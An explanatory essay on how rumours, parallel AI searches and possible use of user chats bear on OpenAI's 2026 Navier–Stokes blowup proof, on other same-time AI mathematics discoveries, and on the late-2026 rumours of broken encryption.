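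Buckmaster alleges that during the calls Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because he works for a competitor. Bubeck denies trying to cut Alpöge out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company offered to let the pair publish first and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten proof. This dispute received much of the attention, but it concerns events after OpenAI had its proof, so it reveals little about how OpenAI found it.

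The pair had wanted several more weeks to make their proofs readable, but published early because of the leak. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop". They also believed they had a blowup for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations, but had not finished checking it.

Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces posts in which he recalls hearing third-hand from an OpenAI employee that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem, and then from another friend at OpenAI that it had solved two. None of the OpenAI employees who spread the story could trace it to anyone outside the company. Glazer later heard that in the original version, Claude had proved true both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

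Almost all of this was wrong. The pair had worked in their own time, with models from both companies, and had not solved a Millennium problem. "True" in the rumour would mean that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down, but the pair had shown that the Euler equations can.

Unrelated events then made the rumour look better founded than it was. On 3 September Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, published a discussion of what might follow if AI solved Navier–Stokes. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI for a large audience, predicted that Anthropic would announce a solution. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by the weekend, the rumour was that an announcement was close. Tao had heard nothing, and Curran had no independent information. Someone who saw the gossip, Tao's posts and Curran's prediction could easily have counted them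 as three separate pieces of evidence.

### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B, and others C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They tried all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

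OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and showed them the Euler proof.

From time to time, the team used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The team also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

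For the 88 hours to end on 5 September, the first agents must have started within about a day of OpenAI hearing the rumour. The 50-hour search that produced the Euler result therefore can't have finished before 3 September. That left the agents at most about 38 hours to apply the result to a problem that had been open for some 90 years.

Their solution is a spinning vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. In Lei and Ren's version, whenever the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and almost ten times shorter, and spins slightly more than ten times as fast. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the energy per unit volume rises about a hundredfold while the volume falls about a thousandfold. The core's energy therefore shrinks as its speed grows without limit, which allows the total energy to stay finite.

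In both cases OpenAI proved a stronger result than the pair had. A blowup is harder to produce without an outside force, so *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), which reviews work in the field, treats the pair's Euler result and the unforced one as separate. The Navier–Stokes proof also had to overcome viscosity, which the Euler equations leave out.

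Other mathematicians spent the autumn working through the proof. Lei and Ren call it a major advance and rewrite part of it more readably, without claiming any original mathematics in their account. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) have already built on the result in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, which constructs, close to any given smooth flow, another that blows up.

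### What the search cost

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. Willison estimated $15 million for all 300 billion tokens, using GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. This assumes that the internal model costs as much to run as customers pay for Astra. The real cost could be lower, because a public price normally includes a profit, or higher, because the internal model may be larger than Astra and Willison didn't count the text that the agents read. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes come to $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate.

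Estimated the same way, the Euler result cost far less. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, a total of about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes search used 880,000 agent-hours if all 10,000 agents ran throughout, and 380,000 if they ran only for the last 38 hours. If every agent wrote at the same speed, the Euler search took between 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens, worth roughly $37,000 to $86,000. Many university departments could pay that much for a result this important, but they couldn't have bought access to the model.

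A $1 million prize would not have justified spending $6.5 million, even if success had been certain. Clay also requires a solution to appear in an approved publication and survive at least two years of scrutiny before it considers paying, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. Willison thinks the company saw an opportunity to demonstrate its newest model. If so, the size of the prize did not limit OpenAI's spending, and a rumour about a famous problem with no prize might have prompted a similar effort.

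### Whether the rumour also told OpenAI where to look

Both sides agree that the rumour helped start the search. According to The Next Web, Altman confirmed that online gossip about a success by Anthropic prompted the attempt, because OpenAI wanted to see whether its own models could match it. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI also learned which problem to attack, or how to attack it.

Buckmaster heard on the calls that the proof used a force, which he took as a warning sign. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen that route, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. By his account, OpenAI's staff first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, but he learned as they talked that a team had been involved, that it had started on the problem without a force, and that it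 had tried easier problems first. In a passage that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent the first prompt after information about his work had reached the company.

Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the search. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," he said, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He also pointed out that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Without it, they couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics, but passing on a hint as short as "try a smooth force" doesn't require expertise.

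Even without a hint, OpenAI had a good reason to try a force, because versions C and D of the official problem allow one. The agents could also read about the method in detail in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which were online. The answer was not much of a secret either, since Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reports that many specialists had said over the years that a breakdown was the right way to bet. If anything, the version of the rumour that Glazer traced would have misled OpenAI by pointing towards versions A and B.

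OpenAI used more than half the tokens, about 170 billion, on problems other than Navier–Stokes, which is further evidence that it didn't know where to look. At Astra's price those tokens would cost $8.5 million, a lot to spend just to disguise a tip.

Mathematicians had long seen the Euler equations as a first step towards Navier–Stokes, so OpenAI could have made them the subject of one of its easier problems without knowing that the pair had been studying them. "The natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, which was online by June. OpenAI's agents also solved the version without a force, and someone who knew what the pair had done would more naturally have chosen the version with one.

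It is harder to rule out a weaker kind of guidance, that the rumour helped OpenAI choose where to concentrate its agents. OpenAI writes that by 6 September it believed, from the rumour, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, but it doesn't say when it came to believe this. If it already believed this when it chose, the rumour may have made the choice easier, although the Euler result would have been reason enough.

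Buckmaster's email could also have helped. He is a well-known specialist in fluids, and he said the rumour was probably about him, which points to Navier–Stokes much more than to any other Millennium problem, even though the email didn't name an equation. OpenAI received it on 3 September, the earliest day the Euler result could have come in. It is not public whether the recipient told the team running the search.

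People at OpenAI clearly made decisions that mattered. They moved the agents and chose which ideas to pass on. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. If timestamped, those prompts would be the best available evidence on this question, because they would show when the groups working on C and D began receiving more agents and whether anybody suggested a method to them.

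### Whether the pair's chats reached the model

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, so OpenAI had the text on its computers. On the calls, Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained the model on these sessions or given it access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. In his statement describing these calls, he also says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and adds, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

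OpenAI replied in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release or accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. De-identified data has had names and other identifying details removed.

In this denial, OpenAI was firm only about looking things up. A model can also pick up an idea during training, and OpenAI said only that it thought this was unlikely. Alpöge praised the company for "coming clean".

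Whether the pair's drafts could have entered the training data depends on the type of accounts they had and the settings. OpenAI may train on what people type into individual ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Axios reported that OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs by default. Buckmaster paid from his research funds, but neither side's description of the dispute specifies the account type or settings.

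OpenAI disclosed that it had been training the new model since 28 August. Buckmaster took this as an admission that it had used data from after his discovery, but a company can begin training in late August on text it collected months before. The pair made their breakthrough only 13 days before the training began, far less than the six months some open-source developers had estimated it takes for new data to reach a model. OpenAI may be faster than that, and it did switch to a further-trained version midway through the search. Drafts from earlier in the year had more time to reach the training data, but the pair were making slow progress then.

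After he started reading OpenAI's proof, Alpöge wrote that it looked more like a proof he and Buckmaster had kept to themselves than like the Euler proof they had released. Altman thought the two sides' approaches were different, but Scientific American reported after Bubeck's press briefing that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's. If Alpöge is right, the resemblance can't have come from the papers he and Buckmaster published.

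It could still have come from a published source that both sides used. Alpöge mentions that he and Buckmaster made puns on the name of the method in their unpublished proof, such as "smooth criminale". This seems to refer to William Criminale, who co-wrote a 1986 paper on waves in fluids whose layers move at different speeds. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, which explains how OpenAI's proof uses oscillating pulses, cites the same paper. Agents that could read the published literature could have found it without seeing anyone's drafts.

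A mistake or an odd choice of notation found only in the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof would be much stronger evidence, but Alpöge mentions no such similarity in the comment.

OpenAI could settle the matter easily if the pair's accounts had training switched off. If training was on, the text would be hard to trace because identifying details are removed. Measuring how much the text helped would be even harder, because OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it and repeat a search that cost millions. It would probably have to repeat the search several times, since a single success or failure could be luck.

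Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, has made a similar complaint about one of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. He and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT, and he was surprised that the model took the same route as he had, since most researchers preferred another. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained on his chats or let the system read them, and OpenAI replied in one line that it had done neither. After reading the Navier–Stokes announcement, he called that reply unjustifiably broad, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026). Thom had switched off training on 29 June, but that doesn't cover his earlier chats. He doesn't claim to have proof that OpenAI used them.

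There would probably be some complaints of this kind even if OpenAI never trained on anyone's chats, although two look more telling than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five specialists had discussed each of the ten August problems with ChatGPT, and that each had a 10% chance of having favoured the route the model later took. On average, five people would then find their own approach in one of OpenAI's proofs. This is most likely to happen to mathematicians who work on famous problems and use AI heavily.

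There is little evidence that the chats helped, and outsiders have no good way to check. Willison complains that AI companies never explain what it means to use someone's data to improve a model. He now asks how likely it is that his work on a Millennium problem would influence a later model and so help someone else solve it first. OpenAI's answer to Buckmaster amounts to saying that the chance is low but can't be ruled out, which doesn't much help a mathematician decide whether to paste an unpublished proof into a chat.

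### Whether OpenAI needed the rumour

The unforced Euler result is the strongest evidence that the model could have succeeded without a rumour. There was no rumour about that problem, which isn't a Millennium problem. The agents went further on it than the pair had, at a small fraction of the cost of the main search, and Bubeck says they used totally different methods.

Other people were getting close too. Scientific American had reported by June that some mathematicians expected a flood of progress on blowups. Within three hours of the pair's release, a group at Caltech announced its own work on an Euler blowup without a force, though Tao pointed out that part of the rigorous proof was still missing. Tao also saw no obstacle in principle to extending the pair's method to Navier–Stokes. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argued that the same result was only a few months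 away using consumer hardware and an ordinary budget. His estimate is a guess, but it shows that an informed observer didn't think the proof depended on a secret.

However, the agents solved only one of the six Millennium problems they tried, and Brown expected them to solve none. A company doesn't usually assign thousands of agents to a problem it expects them to fail at, so without the rumour OpenAI might have started with a much smaller test. But it is unlikely to have ignored the famous problems for long, because it had announced ten mathematical results from Astra only a month before, and its new model was doing even better on mathematical tests.

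The rumour therefore probably affected when OpenAI found the proof much more than whether it did. Even a few weeks' delay could have given the pair time to finish their papers. OpenAI's agents could then have read a published proof of the forced Euler result before they began, which would have made it even harder to work out how much they had found for themselves.

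## Other proofs that two groups found with AI at about the same time

OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof within days of hearing a rumour, but groups that use AI also reach the same result without any rumour. The more often this happens, the less reason we have to think a rumour helped when a second proof follows it. In four other cases from 2026, groups reached the same result, but how much they knew about each other varied widely from case to case.

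### Unclonable encryption, July

Unclonable encryption encodes a message in quantum particles so that an interceptor can't split it into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. It relies on the fact that an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her student Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019. The schemes that followed were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions.

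On 23 July 2026, two papers proved that an efficient scheme can be secure without such assumptions, at least for a single bit sent once. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later. Neither team knew of the other's work, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*.

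The same talk prompted both teams to work on the problem. Earlier that month, Ragavan and Sahai had heard a speaker at the Simons Institute in Berkeley pose it as an open question. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan had failed to solve the problem a couple of years before and was surprised that it was still open. Both teams gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

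The two groups used the model in different ways. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it if necessary. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA to help models develop and criticise possible solutions. Both papers credit the model with the central idea, so finding it evidently didn't depend on using the model in one particular way. The teams have discussed merging their papers, but neither account compares the two proofs step by step.

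The talk told the audience that nobody had solved the problem, which is nearly the opposite of an existence hint. But it gave people a reason to try, as a rumour can. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". If many researchers work like this, a good talk followed by a new model could easily lead several of them to the same proof.

Part of the result had also been published already. Earlier in 2026, Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme that Ananth's AI system first proposed. Ananth did not remember having seen it until just before his paper was due to go online. The remaining step was to prove that the scheme had the stronger kind of security, which Broadbent said was, in hindsight, an obvious thing to look into.

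The three-hour gap makes the coincidence look more remarkable than it was. Ragavan said that the idea was two weeks and a day old, and a gap of a week would have raised the same question about independent discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each team was equally likely to finish at any moment in a 20-day period. The chance that they would finish within three hours and 18 minutes of each other is about 1.4%, but the chance that they would finish within a week of each other is about 58%.

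The teams' contact on the last day may also have shortened the gap. Ragavan had sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students. Lin heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth, then wrote back to Ragavan. Neither account gives the time of that email, so it may have led Ragavan to submit sooner. It can't have helped him find the proof, because he had already sent it to Lin. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of two groups converging without a rumour.

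### The unit distance problem, May

OpenAI announced on 20 May that it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about pairs of points the same distance apart, and other people reproduced the disproof after that. Anthropic reported after the announcement that its model Claude Mythos had a disproof too, so the report can't show by itself that Mythos would have succeeded without the news. Xiao Ma did use the news, since his prompt to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro mentioned that a disproof was known.

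Someone trying to settle a conjecture has to decide how to divide their effort between proving and disproving it. Mathematicians had generally believed that Erdős was right, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, so most would have put their effort into looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

In an example with invented numbers, a searcher can afford 100 runs of a model, and each run that looks for a disproof has a 3% chance of finding one:

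- A searcher who trusts the experts spends 90 runs on a proof and 10 on a disproof, and succeeds 26% of the time.
- A searcher who has no view spends 50 runs on each, and succeeds 78% of the time.
- A searcher who has heard that the conjecture is false spends all 100 on a disproof, and succeeds 95% of the time.

News that a conjecture is false may help an individual mathematician, who can pursue only a few ideas, more than it helps a company with thousands of agents. AI companies can work on both sides of a problem at once, as OpenAI did when it gave its agents both sides of the Navier–Stokes problem.

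A hint can also change how the model behaves. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price were trying batches of Erdős problems on GPT-5.2. They noticed that it made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier than they were. This was an informal observation about a model that is now old, but it is relevant to rumours because anyone can tell a model that a problem has been solved, whether or not it has.

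Ma's prompt may have worked in the same way. If so, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro might have found a disproof before OpenAI announced anything, if someone had told it in April that one was known. Ma would then have benefited from the real announcement mainly by learning which problem to try and what to tell the model about it.

Erik Hoel argued in *But Dumbo could already fly?* that OpenAI's announcement lacked a control, because it didn't show that older models couldn't do the same. Without that evidence, the success might have come from a lot of searching through open Erdős problems, a problem that happened to suit AI, or better prompting, rather than from a better model. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel suggested that all the extra training might have achieved little more than removing the need to tell a model that the problem was already solved.

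That would still be a large change for anyone trying to keep a result secret. If the older model can find a proof only when told that one exists, and the newer model can find it without being told, secrecy protects the proof only from people without the newer model.

Hoel also asked why models weren't solving many more mathematical problems if they were so close to solving them. Soon afterwards, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. The May result therefore looks much less like luck than it did to Hoel, although his point about controls still applies to each individual result.

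### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, October

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the same famous hypothesis, and both dated the discovery to the same day. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts.

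Faster methods existed, but all still took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

OpenAI released its disproof on 26 October and Anthropic released its own later, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) in Computational Complexity. Both papers give a method that takes about 2^(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies *n* is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, one half when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and one sixteenth when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which disproves the hypothesis. But it falls so slowly that, according to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), Anthropic's method beats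 trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches.

Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model found one on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). If both dates are right, news of either success could hardly have prompted the other, because somebody would have had to leak the first result and start a rival search that also finished, all within a day.

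Rumours had more time to spread between the discovery and the release. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the checking, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) also reports that they signed no confidentiality agreement. If any of this reached Anthropic, it could have affected when Anthropic published, but not an algorithm it already had. There is no public evidence of a leak.

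The companies reported these dates themselves, and the dates show when the searches ended but not why they began. Someone at one company could have heard in September that the other was making progress on 3-SAT. There is no public evidence of this, and the hypothesis was famous enough to be an obvious target.

The two methods also have a lot in common. Their running times are the same up to constant factors, and Williams has remarked that the proofs share a novel element. A shared new idea would normally raise more suspicion of copying than a shared old one. But both sides could have drawn on the same literature, as with Navier–Stokes, so we can't tell from the finished proofs whether the similarity came from a leak or a common background.

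The successful run was also cheap, since its 14 million tokens would cost $700 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic used its own internal model, and it excludes failed runs. Even so, OpenAI's agents used about 9,000 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes. A company hardly needs a rumour to justify spending $700 on one problem, though it might need one to justify spending millions.

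Within two days of the papers' release, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Both could read the complete argument, so their speed shows how fast experts can digest a proof, but it isn't evidence of what they could have done with only a rumour that one existed.

### VP ≠ VNP, November

Four weeks later the two companies published proofs of another famous conjecture on the same day. This time they didn't say in their later accounts when they had found the proofs, so this is weaker evidence that they found them at the same time, although the coincidence looks just as striking.

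The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, the two still differ only in the minus signs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), there are fast methods for the determinant, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent has none that uses only additions and multiplications. "Fast" here means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. VP is the class of calculations that are fast in this sense, and VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent.

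On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof by an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The two proofs give different minimum numbers of operations, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's minimum is *n* to the power of the cube root of log *n*, and OpenAI's is *n* to the power of the fourth root of log *n*. If log *n* is 4,096, Anthropic's is *n*¹⁶ and OpenAI's is *n*⁸. Both exponents grow with *n*, so both results prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger.

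On a first look, Aaronson thought the techniques were similar. Both proofs compress a calculation in a highly non-trivial way and then use diagonalization, a classic method of constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that they were released about four hours apart.

OpenAI most likely had its proof, or nearly all of it, before Anthropic published. Four hours is probably too little time to find the proof, write it up and produce a version in Lean. For Navier–Stokes, GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours for the Lean version alone. OpenAI's weaker result also suggests that it didn't simply rework Anthropic's paper, which had the stronger result.

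A company that publishes a proof just after another company does could have had it for hours or for weeks. Suppose, with invented dates, that company A finds a proof on 1 November and company B finds one on 18 November. Both spend time checking and rewriting. When B publishes on 23 November, A has little reason to wait, because it can no longer be first and each day of delay makes its claim to independence less credible. A publishes that afternoon, four hours after B, although the discoveries were 17 days apart.

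AI companies hold results for a while before publishing them. Both disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out ten days after the models found them. OpenAI released its proof of the unique games conjecture on 6 October, along with other results, but the proof is dated 23 September. A manuscript's date can also be later than the discovery. OpenAI's paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis is dated 25 October, nine days after its model found the algorithm.

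A rumour could also have helped one group even if both released their proofs on the same day. If OpenAI had heard in early November that Anthropic had a proof, it could have started a search, succeeded a week later and waited to see when Anthropic would publish. Nothing public suggests that this happened, but the four-hour gap isn't evidence against it, because the public would have seen the same two releases either way.

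Both companies had good reasons to try the problem anyway. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had seen it as a warm-up for P versus NP, which carries a Millennium Prize. Aaronson assumed the AI companies had noticed that P versus NP might come next. A reader of his post pointed to a website where people were already contributing money and agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP. These people started searching because they knew that the problem was famous and that AI had just solved a related one.

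### How often groups should converge by chance

These four cases can't show how often two groups find the same proof, because nobody knows how many times two groups worked on the same problem and only one succeeded, or how many second finders decided not to publish after someone else did. Fortnow reported that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release. If that figure covers all 372 solved problems, the company must have tried more than 3,700. A rival that works through a similar list will solve some of the same problems.

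Two companies are then quite likely to solve some problem on the same day. Suppose they both solve the same 30 problems over 60 days, and each solution is equally likely to come on any of those days. The chance that both solve a given problem on the same day is 1 in 60, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 30 is about 40%. These numbers are invented, and the companies' real successes probably cluster after they finish training a new model, which would make a match more likely. So two disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day are less surprising than they seem in isolation.

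People using AI also rediscover old results without realizing it. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted what he and Price believed was the first solution of an Erdős problem by AI alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 Erdős conjectures that a public website listed as open. It solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine others. The old solutions may have been in a model's training data, so these rediscoveries aren't necessarily independent, but none of them began with a rumour that a solution existed.

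Another DeepMind result suggests roughly how much a rumour could save someone choosing a problem. In May, the company's most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Someone using it on problems picked at random from that list would expect to try about 39 for each success, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A reliable report that this agent had solved a particular problem would save nearly all of that expense, even if it gave no clue to the method. A report that another company's unreleased model had solved it would be less useful, because the problem might still be too hard for any model available to the listener.

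## The rumours of broken encryption in late 2026

In November 2026, a rumour began to spread that an AI company had found a way to break RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of encryption. The rumour had no named source, and no company had published such a result. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on a different kind of encryption. Two days later, American officials disclosed that AI companies had also made discoveries about cryptography now in use, but didn't name the systems affected. Someone who reproduced one of these discoveries might be able to read other people's messages, whereas a rival who reproduces a secret proof in pure mathematics can at worst take the credit for it.

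RSA protects much of online banking, shopping and messaging. A public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and whoever finds the primes can read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. Splitting 3,233 into 53 × 61 is easy, but nobody is known to be able to split the 617-digit numbers in RSA-2048, a common version. A large enough quantum computer could, but nobody has built one. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved replacements that rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a network company, usually combined with an older method.

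### The rumour before 30 November

The rumour began in October, when AI results in mathematics set off speculation on the social network X, according to America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a web page that tracked the evidence. By mid-November, different posts were naming different systems. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, recalls vague claims that "encryption is broken", then claims that RSA was broken along with elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same job with shorter keys. A post about a lattice problem got little attention. The version that spread furthest was that an AI company could factor large numbers in polynomial time and so break RSA.

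A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. For a 2,048-bit key, the third power is about 8.6 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly, but the twentieth power is about 10⁶⁶, far too many for any computer. The rumour could therefore have been true without putting anybody's key at risk.

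The best-known person to support the rumour was Scott Aaronson, the Texas computer scientist who had compared the two VP ≠ VNP proofs. America 2.0 quotes his blog post of 25 November, in which he said he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies were holding back "one or more bombshells" in cryptography. He had not seen the work and was much less confident about what they were. On 27 November he added that he had specific information about one coming result, a theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had no specific information about anything more dangerous.

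News sites soon dropped these limits. On 26 November, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that Aaronson had said OpenAI or Anthropic may have found a polynomial-time way to factor large numbers. A day later, EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that he had rejected a practical version of the same claim. In the passages that America 2.0 quotes, he neither mentions factoring nor rules it out. If two outlets can draw such different messages from signed, public posts, gossip passed privately through several people is likely to change even more.

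BigGo Finance also suggests that the rumour grew out of six AI-written mathematics papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, pointed out that these papers proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long the best existing factoring method takes, but didn't make it any faster. People may have talked about factoring because they misread the papers, but that wouldn't explain what Aaronson had heard from his own sources.

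The rumour reached a much larger audience on the last weekend of November. Elon Musk wrote that he too was hearing "from a few people" that an AI company may have cracked RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, shared a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose broken encryption. The page announced a statement that the panel had not yet published. On Monday, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was looking closely into claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. The headline of Tangermann's article turned this into a warning by the agency that RSA may have been cracked.

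Aaronson had not said that RSA was broken, Musk was repeating the rumour, and the German agency was reviewing it. Only the panel's unpublished statement referred to a real result, and that result turned out to be about something else. Yet a reader could by then have counted all four as signs that RSA had been broken. The Navier–Stokes rumour had gained credibility in much the same way two months earlier.

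### What Anthropic published

Later on 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal version of Claude had found. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice systems. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic had shown the results to the review panel and the American government before publication. The company wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the new standards use.

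The panel called the attack "galactic", computer scientists' term for a method that is better in theory but needs far too much computation to be usable. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, or about 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against simpler, less structured lattices. It expected other researchers to make the attack more efficient, but left open whether it could ever become efficient enough to break the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to lattice methods at the highest security level their systems support, and to combine methods that rely on different mathematics so that breaking one would not be enough to break the encryption.

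NIST published a short statement on 3 December saying that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its new standards. It told organisations to move to them faster and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older methods.

The most repeated version of the rumour was therefore wrong about both the system and the danger. People had heard that AI had broken the encryption used for the past few decades, but the papers described an impractical attack on its replacement. The little-noticed post about a lattice problem was much closer to the truth. Aaronson's second post was right that the result would be theoretical and harmless for now, though it didn't name a system. Before the papers came out, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA. On 30 November itself, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources,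 that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

### Following the wrong rumour

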